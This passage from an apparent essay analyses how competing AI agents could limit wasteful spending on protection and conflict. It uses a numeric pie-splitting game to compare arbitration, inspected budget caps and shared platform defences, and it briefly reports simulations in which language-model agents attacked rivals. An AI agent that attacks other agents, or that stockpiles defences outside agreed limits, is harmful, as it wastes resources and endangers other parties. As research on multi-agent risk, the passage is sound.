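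The service could also hold the joint project's proceeds and pay each agent an agreed share, which would give the agents little reason to fight over them. This works only for assets the service controls. An agent may also be unable to bind its owner to the agreement, because the owner can replace it or deploy a second agent outside the agreement. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists such commitment problems among its seven main risk factors for groups of AI agents.

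Arbitration reduces spending only if a party can't get a better ruling by spending more. Otherwise the agents will spend on evidence and arguments, as the unions and employers in New Jersey did on lawyers. If arbitration lowers decisiveness from 1 to one half, each party in the eleven-unit game spends 1.83 units instead of 2.75. An arbitrator could lower decisiveness by ruling more randomly, but collecting its own evidence would be fairer. Limiting the length of each side's submission is a simple cap, though an agent could still spend heavily on perfecting a short one.

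A cap also works only if someone can inspect the budgets. An agent's computing time and payments leave records, but the records may not show what the time and money were used for. In the whole-number game, a cap of 1 raises the two parties' combined payoff from 5 units to 9, so it is worth having only if inspection uses up less than the 4 units gained.

Showing every agent its rivals' budgets is risky. Seeing what others had or did helped agents cooperate in Yao and colleagues' bidding game, but it led to more attacks in the GPT-5-mini simulation. An inspector could instead report only whether each agent had kept to its limit, which would not reveal which rivals were weak.

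A platform that hosts the agents could instead protect all of them. Suppose one shared defence takes 2 units and keeps outsiders away from all the agents, and the platform prevents its members from attacking each other. Each agent contributes 1 unit and expects to end up with 4.5, the same as under the cap, but with protection against outsiders as well. However, the platform could become too powerful. Without it, each agent would expect only 2.5, so the platform could charge each agent almost 3 units and they would still prefer to stay. It could also seize the pie. Letting agents move to a competing platform, or having an outside auditor check the fees, would limit this power.

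Most of these ideas are still only proposals for AI agents. Researchers have tested messages between language-model agents, the visibility of rivals' choices, and prompts that recommend low bids. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives such agents a protection budget and adds a cap, a guaranteed share for the loser, a binding side payment or a coin toss. Researchers could test all four in the eleven-unit game. A platform could also prescribe one of the bargaining rules that Garfinkel and Syropoulos compared, and developers could change what they reward, but both sides would have to adopt these changes too.

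### Agents that cannot protect themselves

One objection is that an agent without protection is easy to exploit, a weakness the Melting Pot test with an aggressor is meant to detect. In the whole-number game, a selfish rival can take the whole pie from such an agent by spending only 1 unit.

This is a strong argument against disarming alone, but a much weaker one against a moderate cap. If one party keeps to a cap of 1 and the other cheats in the most profitable way, the honest party still expects 2.67 units, slightly more than the 2.5 it would expect with no cap. A rival that cares more about doing damage could spend 4 units and reduce the honest party's payoff to 1.2, though the rival's own payoff would fall to 4.8. The parties could therefore begin with a cap of 2, which gives a cheat little to gain, and lower it as inspection improves.

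Another reply is that someone else can provide the protection. People in a city with a reliable police force don't need private armies, and an agent on a secure platform may not need its own defences. But the agent then depends entirely on the platform, which may fail or side with a richer customer. An agent could reduce that risk by keeping backups elsewhere and retaining the right to withdraw its resources. Neither measure would give it an advantage in a dispute with another customer.

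Neither reply covers rivals that never joined the agreement. A platform can expel a member that breaks its rules, but it can't fine an anonymous attacker or a state. Agents that regularly deal with such outsiders have good reason to keep some protection of their own, and a cap low enough to eliminate waste among members would probably leave these agents too exposed.
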